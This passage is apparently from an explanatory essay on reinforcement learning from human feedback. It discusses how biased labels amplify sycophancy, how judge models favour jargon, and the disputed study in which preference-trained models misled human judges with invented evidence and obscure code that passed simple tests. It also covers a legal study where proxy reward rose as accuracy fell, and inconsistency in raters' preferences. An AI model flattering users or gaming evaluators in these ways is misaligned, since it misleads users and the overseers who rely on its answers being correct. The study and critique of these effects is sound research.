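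Suppose one answer agrees with a user's mistake and another corrects it, and 60 per cent of labellers choose the agreeable one. Under the logistic rule, the learner gives that answer a reward log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 higher, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't remove the difference. Suppose also that the starting model gives each answer half the time, and that optimisation multiplies each probability by exp(5 × learned reward), then rescales them to sum to 1. The agreeable answer becomes 1.5⁵ = 7.6 times as likely as the correction, so the chatbot gives it 88 per cent of the time, although only 60 per cent of labellers preferred it.

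*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a form of labeller bias that predicts when a learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) discusses this result and points out that the effect isn't inevitable, because its direction depends on the bias in the comparisons. If labellers preferred corrections, the same arithmetic would make a chatbot correct people more often.

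Gold models have biases too, but the experiment can't reveal them, because whichever answer the gold model scores higher is correct by definition. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did. Language models acting as judges chose sycophantic answers about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

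The same learned reward could also look good or bad depending on which gold model an experimenter treats as the truth. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, with three reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the existing labels on 73.0 and 74.6 per cent of pairs, but one that scores safety agreed on only 45.2 per cent.

Gao and colleagues' experiments may also have made learning unusually easy, since the gold model and the learners were all versions of GPT-3. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from a different model family than the learners, so their results are a slightly more convincing guide to learning from people.

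### When people approve of wrong answers

When questions have checkable answers, researchers can use human judges and still know which answers are correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. The judges had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The researchers compared answers from small language models before and after preference training.

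Human judges approved more of the models' answers after training, although the answers were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the judges' simple tests.

The cause is now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the original study's code and found that, during training on the reading task, the language model saw only the beginning of each story. In about 87 per cent of cases, that was too little to determine the answer. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

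Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve, but perhaps not all of the original result. They didn't repeat the part with human judges.

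*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. Some labellers do lack that time. But a language model that can't find the right answer can do little to raise its reward except sound convincing, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that can find it.

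*Better Call Reward* (2026), a newer study of legal questions, shows a similar gap without human judges. The model's accuracy fell from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the proxy reward it was optimising rose. Of 320 test questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. It is unknown whether they would have fooled a lawyer.

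*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured how people respond to wrong advice by having them discuss claims with an AI system or a human adviser. A helpful track record made the AI system more persuasive, but not the human adviser. True claims had the clearest advantage over false ones when the adviser arguing for them was human. Labellers who trust a chatbot may therefore be worse at noticing its mistakes.

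Correctness is also just a small part of what people want from chatbots. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a fact-check of 50 answers from rated conversations. Only 12 contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user had chosen the option with the most mistakes. Most of the other conversations were about recommendations, feelings, politics or morals, where researchers have no answer key to check people's approval against.

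### Labels made up on the spot

Both substitutes assume that labels express definite preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often don't have any to express. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that small changes in wording can change their answers. The team looked for the same behaviour in two datasets of human ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

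In PRISM, where people rated chatbot answers, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The team examined 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot. These proportions cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common such ratings are overall.

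In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but were worded differently, 71 per cent of the pairs of scores were within 15 points of each other and 17 per cent were more than 30 apart. The paper also reports an overall inconsistency rate of 36 per cent for this dataset, but that figure seems to include pairs that the team thought people should rate differently.

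The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency was not random. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the remaining raters were right. A rater who scores every prompt at 95 is never inconsistent, so the filter may favour raters who consider everything harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether such filtering produces better reward models.

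Scores are also less stable than comparisons. Someone who becomes stricter during a session may score every answer 20 points lower and still rank the answers in the same order. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two answers is sometimes a more direct task, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their doubts are strongest for value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral.

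Learners can allow for unreliable raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes a common method, which gives each rater a separate β, the number that set how consistent the random simulated labeller was. Raters who choose almost at random then hardly affect the learned reward. This handles carelessness well, but it can't correct a bias shared by a group of raters, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency was associated with more lenient ratings.

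Another reply is that labels can be useful without expressing anyone's private preference. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between labels that extend the designers' judgement, labels that serve as evidence, and labels through which raters exercise their own authority. If a company wants raters to apply its written policy, they only have to apply it correctly. The public's actual values matter a great deal, though, if the company presents the labels as representing them.

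D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that developers combine survey research with content moderation when they collect preferences. Developers select people, ask them questions and combine their answers, as survey researchers do, but the answers also determine what the chatbot may say. Developers tell raters in advance what counts as good and then filter out or average away disagreement, so the result partly reflects the developers' own views. D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that current practice falls short of survey standards, for example in defining whose opinions the labels represent and in checking that the questions measure what they are meant to.

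In the delivery game, rewording the question shifted people's labels, which supports the concern about instructions. Outsiders can rarely check for such effects in chatbots. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it by 2026.

Teaching raters a reward could help test Ghafouri and colleagues' filter. An experimenter could teach raters a points system for customer-service replies, repeat some pairs exactly and others in different words, and remove the inconsistent raters. If the remaining labels matched the points better, the filter would have removed errors and not just lenient people. In the delivery game, many people who knew the rules still preferred a collision with a sheep at least once, so inconsistent answers don't prove that a rater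 has no preference.

But teaching people a reward can't show whether they had a stable preference beforehand, because the teaching gives them one. Someone who has learned that a polite greeting earns two points may score "Hello" the same way every time without caring any more about greetings than the person who gave one greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100.
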